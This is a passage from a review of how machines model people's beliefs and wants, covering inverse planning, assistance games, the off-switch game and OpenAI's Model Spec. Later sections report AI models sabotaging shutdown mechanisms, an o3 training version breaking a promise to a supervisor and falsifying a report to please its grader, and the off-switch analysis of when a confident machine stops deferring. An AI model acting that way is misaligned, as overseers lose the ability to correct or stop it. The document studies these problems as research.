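Later work has extended the method to more kinds of evidence. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applies it to sentences about what someone thinks or knows. The computation required is a harder limit to overcome, because exact planning under uncertainty is intractable in general. The food-truck model considers a handful of possible worlds, but a kitchen with real people in it has far more.

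### Learning the model from examples

A designer can also train a neural network to model how agents behave. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced an early system of this kind, ToMnet. It learned to predict artificial agents' next actions from data on how many such agents moved around small grid worlds.

ToMnet stores two kinds of knowledge separately. Its trained weights hold what is common to all the agents in its training data, which the researchers call its general theory of mind. For each new agent, it condenses a few observations into a short list of numbers, which is the agent-specific part. This is close to Cuzzolin's two-step definition.

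Some of the agents could see only part of their world, and ToMnet learned without explicit instruction that such agents can act on false beliefs. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) reports that ToMnet also performed well with new kinds of agents. A successor, ToMnet+, inferred who was friendly with whom and predicted where an agent wanted to go with over 80% accuracy.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to write down a rule such as noisy rationality. If the agents in the training data share a peculiar weakness, the network can learn to predict the behaviour it produces. But the task doesn't require the network to distinguish an agent that wants the blue square from one that keeps going there by mistake, and a machine designed to help the agent has to make that distinction.

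### Rules about roles, respect and trust

Belief-desire-intention agents are more explicit. They store their beliefs, their goals and the plans they have committed to as separate entries, and reason about them with rules. A partner model in this style is a similar set of entries about a person.

The growing number of entries is a problem. Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Abstracting Minds* that the machine should condense them into a few broad concepts that people also use, such as respect or trust. Their proposal is more a relative of the belief-desire-intention design than an instance of it, because they mention such models only as a tool for later work and use epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge and belief, for the formal version.

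In the running example, a human doctor has interviewed and examined a patient and suspects one disease, while an agent doctor has analysed the scans and suspects another. The agent knows that its colleague went to a top medical school and recently won a prize, and believes that her diagnostic record is perfect. It condenses this into "she is an excellent doctor", and then into "I respect her", and may therefore defer to her. It can also reason from her perspective to estimate whether she respects it. In a different case, where she respects the agent but it has little respect for her because she is inexperienced, it can keep to its diagnosis and urge her to look at the scans again.

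*TOMA*, by Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues (2025), writes such steps as a logical derivation. Let A be the agent and D the human doctor, and read K_A as "A knows that" and B_A as "A believes that":

K_A Doctor(D)

K_A MedicalCollaboration(A, D)

B_A ( Doctor(D) and MedicalCollaboration(A, D) → Trust(A, D) )

therefore B_A Trust(A, D)

The agent's trust in the doctor depends on context, because her profession would be no reason to trust her if the two were rivals at an auction. She may have stricter criteria for trusting the agent, and might want to know that it communicates well and is good at its job. The agent would be projecting if it assumed that her criteria were the same as its own. Once it has worked out what she still needs in order to trust it, it can respond, for instance by demonstrating its abilities. If it notices that the patient does not trust the doctor and that she is unaware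 of this, it can warn her that his answers may be unreliable.

Rules like these are useful because a person can read them and object, and because they need very little data, which suits a new partnership. But respect seems a poor way to settle a diagnosis. In an imagined conversation in *Abstracting Minds*, the two doctors resolve their dispute with medical facts. The scans make the disease the agent suspects 80% likely, but the test that would confirm it is invasive. That disease progresses slowly, while the one the doctor suspects is common and progresses fast. So they treat the fast one now and watch for the other. An agent that deferred to a prizewinner would not have had this conversation, and the scans would have been wasted. Erdogan and colleagues accept that such abstractions can oversimplify and that they suit some settings badly, including those where precision matters most.

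The evidence for the approach is thin. These two papers work through examples by hand. *Computational Theory of Mind with Abstractions for Effective Human-Agent Collaboration* (Erdogan, Verbrugge and Yolum, 2024) and *Effective Maintenance of Computational Theory of Mind for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) add tests, but with simulated agents instead of doctors.

### Language models that keep a file on the user

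Agents built on language models can store a partner model as ordinary text. In *ToM-SWE* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one agent writes code and a second agent only models the user. The second agent's memory has three levels: complete records of past sessions, a summary of what the user wanted and preferred in each session, and an overall profile. When the coding agent is unsure what a request means, it asks the second agent, which searches its memory and replies with suggestions such as keeping edits small. The second agent updates the profile after each session.

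To test the system, the researchers took 500 real software problems and made the instructions vague. They paired the problems with 15 user profiles, which they had derived from 453 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. Another language model played the user, and its behaviour followed the profile. A terse user, for example, would answer only one question and might refuse to continue if the agent asked too many. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the coding agent, the system solved 59.7% of the problems, against 18.1% for the same agent without a user model. (The paper's introduction gives 57.4% and 13.5%.)

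Condensing the old sessions into explicit preferences seems to be what helped, though part of that gap could come from having access to the sessions at all. Agents that could search the raw records themselves also did worse than the system with the user model, and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet the search lowered the success rate from 18.7% to 14.4%. On a second benchmark, where the agent had no history and had to ask about vague instructions, the system's advantage was much smaller, at 63.4% against 51.9%.

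The simulated users also gave higher satisfaction ratings to the agent that modelled them (3.62 out of 5, against 2.57), sometimes even when it failed. The rate of high ratings for failed tasks was 21.5%, against 8.8% without the user model. Zhou and colleagues read 44 of these cases and found that the users were rewarding careful work and clear communication and had not been misled. This is reassuring for a programming assistant but worrying for an agent with divided loyalties, because a good partner model can raise satisfaction without improving results.

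Seventeen professional developers then used the system in their own work for three weeks. They accepted 74% of its 174 suggestions unchanged and another 12% after changes. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers collected no code, to protect privacy, so the results show that the developers welcomed the suggestions but not that the suggestions improved the software. The suggestions were much less successful when a request was extremely vague.

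In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) train an assistant to predict what the user will say next. The assistant drafts an answer, predicts the user's reply, and rewrites the draft if the predicted reply is a complaint. It may repeat this up to three times before showing the user an answer. During training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including the discarded ones, and the assistant learns from the difference between the predicted and actual replies.

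On competition mathematics, accuracy rose to 79.6%, from 74.1% for the same model trained only on the reward for good and efficient conversations. The gains in coding and writing were smaller, and the coding gain (51.1 against 48.9) is within the margin of error. Removing only the training in prediction lowered the score in all three areas. With that training, the simulated users had to send 8% fewer replies in coding and 17% fewer in writing.

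When the researchers pushed the assistant to keep asking questions, its scores fell in every area. Without that push, it stopped asking in mathematics, where the problem already contains everything it needs, but kept asking in about a third of its turns on writing tasks, where the user has much more left to explain. Zeng and colleagues point out that when only the user knows something, predicting the reply is just guessing, and the assistant should ask.

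This is arguably zero-order theory of mind by the definition used so far, since the assistant models what the user will say and need not represent why. It works well for anticipating complaints, but it would be less useful in the kitchen, where the person does not yet know there is anything to complain about.

Both projects rely mainly on simulated users. Zhou and colleagues note that such users can know too much and comply too readily, and Zeng and colleagues say the most important next step is a study with real people.

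### Why behaviour alone does not reveal what people want

All these methods need some assumption about how wants turn into actions. In the kitchen example, it was the 0.9 probability that the person walks to where they think the drink they want is. If they reliably walked away from it instead, the 0.9 would become 0.1, and the same walk to the left cupboard would make "wants coffee and thinks it is on the right" the most likely pair, at about 0.53. Nobody chooses a drink this way, but people do put off work they care about and buy things they regret.

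Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of watching can supply the missing assumption. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R specifies what the person wants, and the planner *p* turns those wants into behaviour, with all the person's biases and blunders included. The behaviour itself, π, covers what the person would do in every possible situation. They then make the task as easy as possible by supposing that the machine already knows π perfectly. It only has to find a planner and a reward function that fit:

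*p*(R) = π

Any reward function R fits a person's observed behaviour π, because we can pair R with a planner that produces π whatever R is. The behaviour therefore does not rule out any hypothesis about what the person wants.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when several theories fit the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and find that it favours absurd ones:

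| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing, since every outcome is worth 0 | Does π regardless |
| To do exactly what they are doing at each moment | Takes the action they want most right now |
| To avoid exactly what they are doing at each moment | Takes the action they want least right now |

Each of these takes barely more space than a description of the behaviour, and no explanation that reproduces the behaviour can be much shorter than that. A believable account has to include more. It must record which biases the person has and how strong each one is. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would need thousands of such details. (This step is an informal argument,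 and they label it a conjecture.)

Worse, every plausible account of what a person wants and how well they pursue it has an opposite that is about equally simple. In the opposite account, the person wants the reverse of everything and is exactly as bad at getting it as they are good at getting what they want in the first account. A machine that adopted the opposite account would predict the person's behavior perfectly but work against everything they want.

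More observation cannot resolve this ambiguity, because π already includes what the person would do in every situation. Observation does help with other ambiguities. For example, if the machine cannot tell whether someone likes tea or just likes the left cupboard, it can wait until somebody moves the tea. The possible harm is also large, because whatever a machine does without knowing R, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

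### Replies to the objection

The proof applies to people as much as to machines, yet people infer one another's wants every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that building a small set of them into a machine, along with enough data, will be sufficient for it to infer what a person wants.

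The food-truck experiments can be read as a test of such an assumption. The simple rule that people mostly do what serves their desires, given their beliefs, was enough to reproduce what onlookers thought about a stranger's choice of lunch, but it is unlikely to be enough for harder cases. Noisy rationality allows for random slips, but many human errors are systematic. If someone means to be asleep by eleven but watches videos until one every night, an observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that they prefer the videos.

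Some researchers therefore model particular biases. Owain Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as shortsighted planning and an excessive pull towards immediate rewards. This method can separate what the late-night viewer wants from the biases that affect their choices, but only if researchers have included those biases in the model. Others propose learning the planner from data, starting with one that is close to noisily rational and adjusting it to fit the person. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt promising, but the starting planner is still an assumption that doesn't come from the data.

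An observer can also look at how a person reached a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to match his bet. Her cards are very strong, but Bob is behaving very confidently. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because of his confidence. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but they lead to the same move. If Alice were a program, someone could read the code to check whether it uses the cards or Bob's behaviour in its calculations. With a human Alice, they would first have to find out what the relevant activity in her brain represents.

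The simplest approach is for the machine to ask. Answers are also behaviour that the machine must interpret, and people can be wrong about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions changes what people report about their values. Still, assuming that people usually mean what they say about everyday preferences, such as wanting tea, is much safer than assuming a complete theory of human error. Assistance games, which the next section covers, build on this by keeping the machine uncertain about what the person wants.

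The objection therefore matters little for small everyday favours. The assumption that people walk towards what they want is nearly always right, and a mistake leads only to an unnecessary remark. The objection matters far more when people make large, predictable errors and somebody gains from treating those errors as wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the sales that people really like the product. A lender's chatbot could likewise treat every payday loan as evidence that the borrower really wanted it.

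Assuming instead that much of what people do is error is also dangerous, because it gives a machine a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a robot devoted to an irrational person's preferences would take control away from that person. If the care robot treats its patient's refusal as a mistake, it will keep pressing him to take the medicine, and if it treats the refusal as what he wants, it will stop. The robot could not determine which interpretation is right from his past refusals alone, even with a perfect record of them.

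## Giving the machine the person's interests as its own

A designer can try to prevent conflicts of interest by building a machine that gains only when the person gains. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proposed the best-known form of this idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers now call it an assistance game. The person and the machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so the machine has to find out.

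A robot that watches Ana every morning can infer that she wants coffee. In an assistance game, the robot shares her reward, so it gains when she gets coffee. If it instead copied her desire, it would try to get coffee for itself.

At each step of the game, both receive

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state of the world, and a_H and a_R are the actions of the person and the machine. The reward parameter θ represents everything about the person's wants that affects the reward. Both sides see the state and each other's actions, but only the person observes θ. The machine starts with a prior probability for each possible value of θ, and the person also knows this prior. The best pair of strategies is the one with the highest expected total reward.

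Any joint action that is best for the person is then also best for the machine, so the two have no conflict of interest under Kampik and colleagues' definition. The machine can still do the wrong thing if it is wrong about θ. The guarantee also covers only one person, so it doesn't settle what the machine should do for several people who want different things. It also gives a company with sponsors no reason to build a machine that serves only the user.

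### Why the person teaches and the machine learns

The shared reward leads the machine to learn and the person to teach, without anyone programming the machine or telling the person to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show this with an example in which Ana and a robot make paperclips and staples. Ana goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to Ana and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she very slightly prefers staples.

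If Ana works as though she were alone, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. A robot that expects her to work this way concludes that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, which is 0.02 less, but the robot concludes that she values both equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her, which is 4.1 more.

If she prefers staples, making one of each is better whenever

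50 + 1 > (90 + 2)(1 − θ)

which holds for any θ above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.55.

Inverse planning usually assumes that the person pursues their goal efficiently, and Ana has just broken that assumption to be understood. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users of such machines to do the same. They also simulated a robot that learns from a demonstrator's path across a grid. An efficient demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while one trying to teach visited both good areas. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot made better choices after the teaching demonstrations. Because the demonstrators were algorithms, the simulation doesn't show whether people would teach this way.

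The machine has a simpler reason to learn. Its mistakes about θ reduce its reward by exactly as much as they reduce the person's, so it benefits from watching or asking whenever what it learns could change what it does.

### Reading an instructive action

The meaning of a person's instructive action depends on how the machine will interpret it, and how the machine should interpret it depends on whether the person is teaching. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) found a class of games in which the person and the machine can resolve this circularity with a single round of reasoning about each other.

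In their example, a person (again called Ana) and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already in place, one on top of the other, and Ana and the robot each add one more. The squat shape needs both new blocks at the side. The tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Ana and the robot each gain 1 point for every correct block and lose 1 point for every wrong one.

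Ana wants the squat shape and puts her block at the side. A literal robot assumes that she builds as though she were alone. Someone who wanted the squat shape would always have made this move, and someone who wanted the tall one would have made it half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the squat shape was b, Bayes' rule raises it to

b / ( b + (1 − b)/2 ) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, this comes to 1/3, so the robot still considers the tall shape more likely and puts its block on top. Ana would have done no better by starting on top, because that would have convinced the robot that she wanted the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, she can't get the squat shape whatever she does, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't change this.

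Now suppose Ana foresees how the literal robot will respond, and knows that it sometimes slips. With b = 0.2 and a fairly error-prone robot (β = 1 in the formula for noisy rationality), she can expect these rewards:

| Ana wants | If she places her block at the side | If she places it on top |
|---|---|---|
| The squat shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the tall shape now has a reason to start on top, because a block at the side might lead the robot to add another one there. Each shape therefore has its own best first move. A robot that expects Ana to reason this way can take a block at the side as a sign that she wants the squat shape, and if she is perfectly rational, it can be certain. Ana needs second-order theory of mind for this, since she considers what the robot thinks she wants, and the robot needs third-order theory of mind to anticipate her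 reasoning.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this one round gives the best possible result in any game where every goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by signalling. The paperclip game does not meet the second condition, because Ana had to give up 0.02.

Other researchers had already objected that such a robot relies heavily on the person's intention to teach. In the block example, suppose Ana builds as though she were alone and wants the squat shape one time in five. The literal robot spoils the squat shape every time she wants it, which is 20% of the time. The third-order robot gets those cases right, but it goes wrong whenever she wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, which is 40% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives the person more control, whatever she intends. Ana can indeed get either shape once she knows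 the convention, but somebody may have to explain it to her first. They tested the method only by computation, without human builders.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the same idea to a machine that a person may want to stop. A machine that is certain of its objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. The paper shows that a machine that is uncertain about what the person wants can instead have a reason to leave the switch working.

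The machine is considering an action and has three options. It can act without consulting the person, switch itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person either allow it or switch the machine off. Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth +10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −20, and the person knows which value is correct.

- Acting alone is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
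- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

The machine defers because it learns something from the person's decision. If the person is perfectly rational, deferring is never worse than the other two options, whatever the numbers, and it is strictly better as long as the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

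People make mistakes, though. Say the person makes the wrong decision at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.4 × e × (−20) = 6 − 14e

This is above 0 only while e is below 3/7, or about 43%. A person who decided by tossing a coin would make deferring worth −1, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. Such a person is no more informative than a lightning strike that happens to cut the power. (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a gentler model, in which people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake.)

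### How deference fades

The machine's reason to defer shrinks as it becomes surer of what the person wants. Keep the values of +10 and −20, and let the machine grow more confident that the action is good:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting alone | Deferring | Deferring is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
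| 1 | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

A machine that is 99% sure it is right will override a person who is wrong 5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a completely sure machine has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Even with a perfect person, it does just as well acting on its own as deferring.

They also argue that it is sometimes right for a machine's deference to fade. If a self-driving car is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has a fairly good estimate of what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

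The table uses the machine's own estimate of the probability, which can be wrong. If the true value of θ is not among those the machine considers possible, more evidence can make it confident in a false one. It will then stop deferring just when the person most needs to stop it. The machine may also have reason to stop deferring because questions take up the person's time, which the calculation leaves out. At 99% confidence, even a person who never errs improves the result by only 0.2, so a question isn't worth asking if the time it takes is worth more than that.

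A person can also look more error-prone than they are. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider someone choosing between two options they cannot rank. A customer service worker, for instance, might care about both the shop's money and its returns policy, and have no fixed way to trade them off. If a machine makes her pick between a cheap option and a fair one, she may pick differently on different days. A machine that assumes she has a complete ranking will attribute the reversals to error, which raises its estimate of e and gives it less reason to defer to her.

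They propose letting the person answer that she cannot choose, and having the machine represent her wants with several utility functions instead of one. This matters in practice because developers commonly train language models on comparisons in which people must pick one of two answers.

### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped that assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They found that even when the machine has exactly the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational, the machine may still do best by acting without giving the person a chance to switch it off.

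In their example, a machine helps someone delete files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The machine has some code that is either old-style or new-style, and only the machine knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values for both of them:

| Operating system | Old-style code | New-style code |
|---|---|---|
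| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the machine always asks. The person can't tell which code it has, so she decides by the average value of running it. She refuses on version 1.0, where that average is −1, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is 2. The average result over all four cases is then 1.

They do better if the machine runs old-style code without asking and asks only about new-style code, which raises the average to 7/4. Running the old-style code risks little, since the worst outcome is −1, and the person can now infer that if the machine asks, the code must be new-style.

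The machine gains nothing here at the person's expense, since she also prefers 7/4 to 1. But someone who watched it run code without permission could not tell whether it was bypassing her for her own good. An easy remedy in this example is to let the machine tell her which code it has. She could then make every decision herself, and the average would be 2.

Garber and colleagues prove that when full communication lets the person know everything the machine knows, always deferring to the person is among the machine's best strategies. Giving the person only some more information, or allowing the two a limited amount of communication, never lowers the reward they can expect, but in some games the machine defers less often under the best strategy. A designer who adds a short status message to make a machine more obedient could therefore make it less obedient.

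### Playing the game at a realistic size

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals, because planning under uncertainty about θ requires so much computation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much larger assistance game, set in a version of the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house that the assistant has never seen, and the assistant tries to help. There are more than 10^400 possible houses. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns both of them 1 point, and each incorrect one loses them both 1 point.

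A standard reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error from the points alone, mostly failed. Early in training, nearly everything the assistant built was wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. But they warn that this abandons the shared reward and could be dangerous. The assistant might stop the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

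AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. A separate search procedure then tries out sequences of actions against those predictions. With a simulated person, the assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the number of blocks the person had to place or break from 200 to 158.

The simulated person mattered a great deal. Models predicted real players badly when they assumed that people build almost optimally. The most useful model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five players.

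Real players then built the same house alone and with each of three assistants, in random order. They rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for an assistant that had learned to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others. This is good evidence that the method works with people when the goal is clear. But the players had a set house to build, so the experiment didn't test goals that are vague or change during the task.

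Sharing a reward also doesn't ensure that two players understand each other's actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game that repeats over many rounds, in which the person's wants may differ from round to round and the assistant sees only what the person does. With ten possible wants and five actions for each side, there are about 30 billion pairs of strategies. The two sides also have to settle on what each action means without planning it together.

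Their algorithms guarantee that, in the long run, the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher share in every game, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. Many games will go better than this worst case. A bigger limitation is that the person must follow an algorithm too, changing strategy only rarely so that the assistant can keep up. People may do something similar when they train a dog or a new colleague, but nobody has shown that they do it well enough for the guarantee to apply.

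### Training may not produce the shared goal

Everything so far assumes that the machine's reward is the person's. A designer can write this into a model of a game, but developers don't write goals into a language model. They use reinforcement learning to adjust it towards outputs that score well with a grader, which is usually automated. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models through assistance games, in which a simulated user has a task hidden from the assistant, and a second model that knows the task judges the result. An assistant that merely fooled the user would score badly. But the assistant would still be learning from a judge's score, and it could learn to pursue that score rather than the user's interests.

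People can't tell from a machine's behaviour during training whether it has adopted users' interests as its own. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model whose goal is to serve users will act the same as one whose goal is to satisfy the grader. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem with the roles reversed, since people now have to infer the machine's goals.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell whether a model is following the grader or someone else's preferences. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four stages of a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They then trained copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, which described what the grader rewards and what someone else prefers. One copy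 might learn that the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another, while a second copy would learn the reverse. If the copies' behaviour changes to match what the documents say the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

The method requires the parties to have opposing tastes. In early trials, the researchers taught models only one party's taste, and the models often assumed that everyone else shared it. A model that assumes users share the grader's taste may follow that taste simply to please users.

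On harmless matters of coding style, later versions of the models sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones, whether it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. The models' choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little over training.

In a second experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete its task only by breaking the promise. The latest version broke its promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finished tasks and the leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time after learning the reverse. The earliest version did so 40% and 24% of the time. The latest version had already broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents, so the striking result is that it broke its promise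 far less often when it believed that honesty would score well. The same pattern appeared in a test where the model could falsify a report.

These were intermediate versions without safety training, so the percentages don't describe any model that OpenAI has released. The rise was also weak or uncertain in two of the four main coding tests. Still, the experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a machine that closely tracks someone's wishes, but those wishes may be the grader's. Such a machine could reason just as the off-switch game describes and still defer to the wrong party.

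### Deference by rule

A developer can also require a machine to accept correction, however confident it is. This avoids the fading problem, but it can lower the expected value of the outcome. Using the earlier numbers, suppose the machine is 99% sure that its action is good and the person errs 10% of the time. By the machine's estimate, acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring about 8.9, so the rule lowers the expected value by 0.8. But if the machine is overconfident and the true probability is 60%, acting alone is worth −2 and deferring 4.6, so the rule raises the expected value by 6.6. The rule protects against errors in the machine's model of the person, and it is worth having unless such errors are rare.

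OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, combines a rule with inference. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced a new version in October 2026, explains that the inference is needed because models must understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new section describes how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want, which amounts to guidance on building a partner model.

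The rules limit what the model may do with that picture. OpenAI sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. The new version of the Model Spec also adds a principle that the model should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop it, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026).

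Benavoli and colleagues show mathematically what it takes for a machine to always put a shutdown rule ahead of its task. A machine that gets 100 points for obeying a shutdown instruction will still disobey if finishing its task is worth 101 points. Any finite bonus has this weakness, so they give the instruction strict priority. When someone orders a shutdown, the machine first rules out every action that evades it, then compares the values of the remaining actions.

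Strict priority settles which consideration wins, but someone still has to decide whose instruction counts. The toddler in the car shouldn't make the final decision, and a rule that excludes toddlers needs a way to recognise other people who are in no state to decide. Rules also need interpretation in hard cases. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz finds the new version close to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to make difficult choices.

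Like a shared goal, a rule has to survive training. The late version of o3 broke an explicit promise when it believed that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and it could break a rule about shutdown for the same reason. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues warned language models that starting the next task would shut them down. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown mechanism to keep working. Models should put the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, above a user's requests. Yet most models resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

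## Negotiating when interests differ

A machine that bargains for one side cannot adopt the interests of the person on the other side. A letting agency's software, for example, works for the landlord, while the tenant wants a lower rent. Both sides would still rather sign a lease than reach no deal, so this is a mixed-motive situation. A partner model could help the software find terms that suit both, such as a longer lease at a lower rent, but it could also help it work out the most the tenant would pay.

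In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) studied this kind of bargaining by building software agents that reason at different orders of theory of mind and having them trade with one another and with students. The agents exchange offers without words, which makes them much simpler than the language models that now negotiate in ordinary text, but also lets researchers follow every step of their reasoning.

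### The game

The agents play Colored Trails, which Grosz, Kraus and colleagues designed for research on how people and software make decisions together. Two players start at the centre of a five-by-five board with tiles in five colours. Each has four coloured chips and must give up a chip of the matching colour to step onto a neighbouring tile. Each also has a goal tile three or four steps from the centre. Neither player knows the other's goal.

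A player earns

- 100 points for every step towards the goal,
- another 500 for reaching it, and
- 50 for every chip left over.

Before moving, the players take turns proposing a new distribution of the chips. The player who receives an offer can accept it, make a counter-offer or withdraw, in which case both players keep the chips they had. Each player loses 1 point per round of offers.

Trade can help both players because a chip worth 50 points to one as a spare can be worth 600 to another who needs it for the last step. The players also compete, since each wants to end up with the spare chips. There are 5²⁴ possible boards, about 60 quadrillion, so an agent can't rely on having seen the same situation before.

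### One exchange at three orders

Suppose a software agent is trading with Ben. The agent has one black chip, two grey chips and a fourth chip that it never trades. Ben has three white chips and a grey one. With its own chips, the agent can take two steps towards its goal and have its two grey chips left, for a score of 300. A white chip would get it to the goal. Ben first offers his grey chip for the agent's black one, a trade that would make the agent's goal harder to reach.

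**Zero-order.** A zero-order agent learns which offers partners accept. It groups past offers by how many chips each side gave up, whatever their colours. If partners accepted 220 of the 250 offers in which it gave two chips for one, it starts the next game with an 88% chance of acceptance for any offer of that kind. It then calculates

expected score = P(accepted) × score with the trade + (1 − P(accepted)) × score without it

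The agent also adjusts these chances based on Ben's own offer. Ben has asked to end up with three white chips and a black one, so the agent lowers its estimate for any offer that would leave him with fewer chips of either colour than he asked for. The size of the cut depends on the agent's learning speed, a number from 0 to 1. At a speed of 0.2, the agent cuts the estimate by 20% for each colour that falls short.

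Say the agent's record gives the first offer below a 30% chance of acceptance and the other two a 60% chance. Leaving out the small cost of each round, the expected scores are:

| The agent's offer | Its score if Ben accepts | Expected score before Ben's offer | Expected score after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grey chip for two white | 900 | 480 | 415 |
| Two grey chips for one white | 800 | 600 | 492 |
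| Two grey chips and the black one for two white | 800 | 600 | 540 |

The agent now prefers offers that include the black chip. It has only changed the numbers attached to its offers, though an onlooker might think it had understood what Ben wants.

**First-order.** A first-order agent asks why Ben would make such an offer. It puts itself in his place with each of the twelve possible goals and works out how the trade would change his score. Since it would never propose a trade that lowered its own score, it assumes that Ben wouldn't either, and rules out every goal for which his offer would not help him. It weighs the remaining goals by how good the offer is compared with the best one he could have made:

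new P(goal) ∝ old P(goal) × (1 + value of the offer he made) / (1 + value of his best offer)

If Ben's goal were the bottom left corner, his offer would gain him only 50 points, and he could have gained 150 by giving up a white chip instead of the grey one. That goal is therefore unlikely. If his goal were the bottom right corner, the offer would gain him 600. Inferring a goal from offers in this way is a form of inverse planning.

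The inference can change the agent's reply. If Ben's goal is at the far bottom right, he would rather have two grey chips for one white than the offer that includes the black chip. For any other goal, the offer with the black chip suits him at least as well. The zero-order agent adds the black chip only because Ben asked for one, so it can miss the trade he would prefer.

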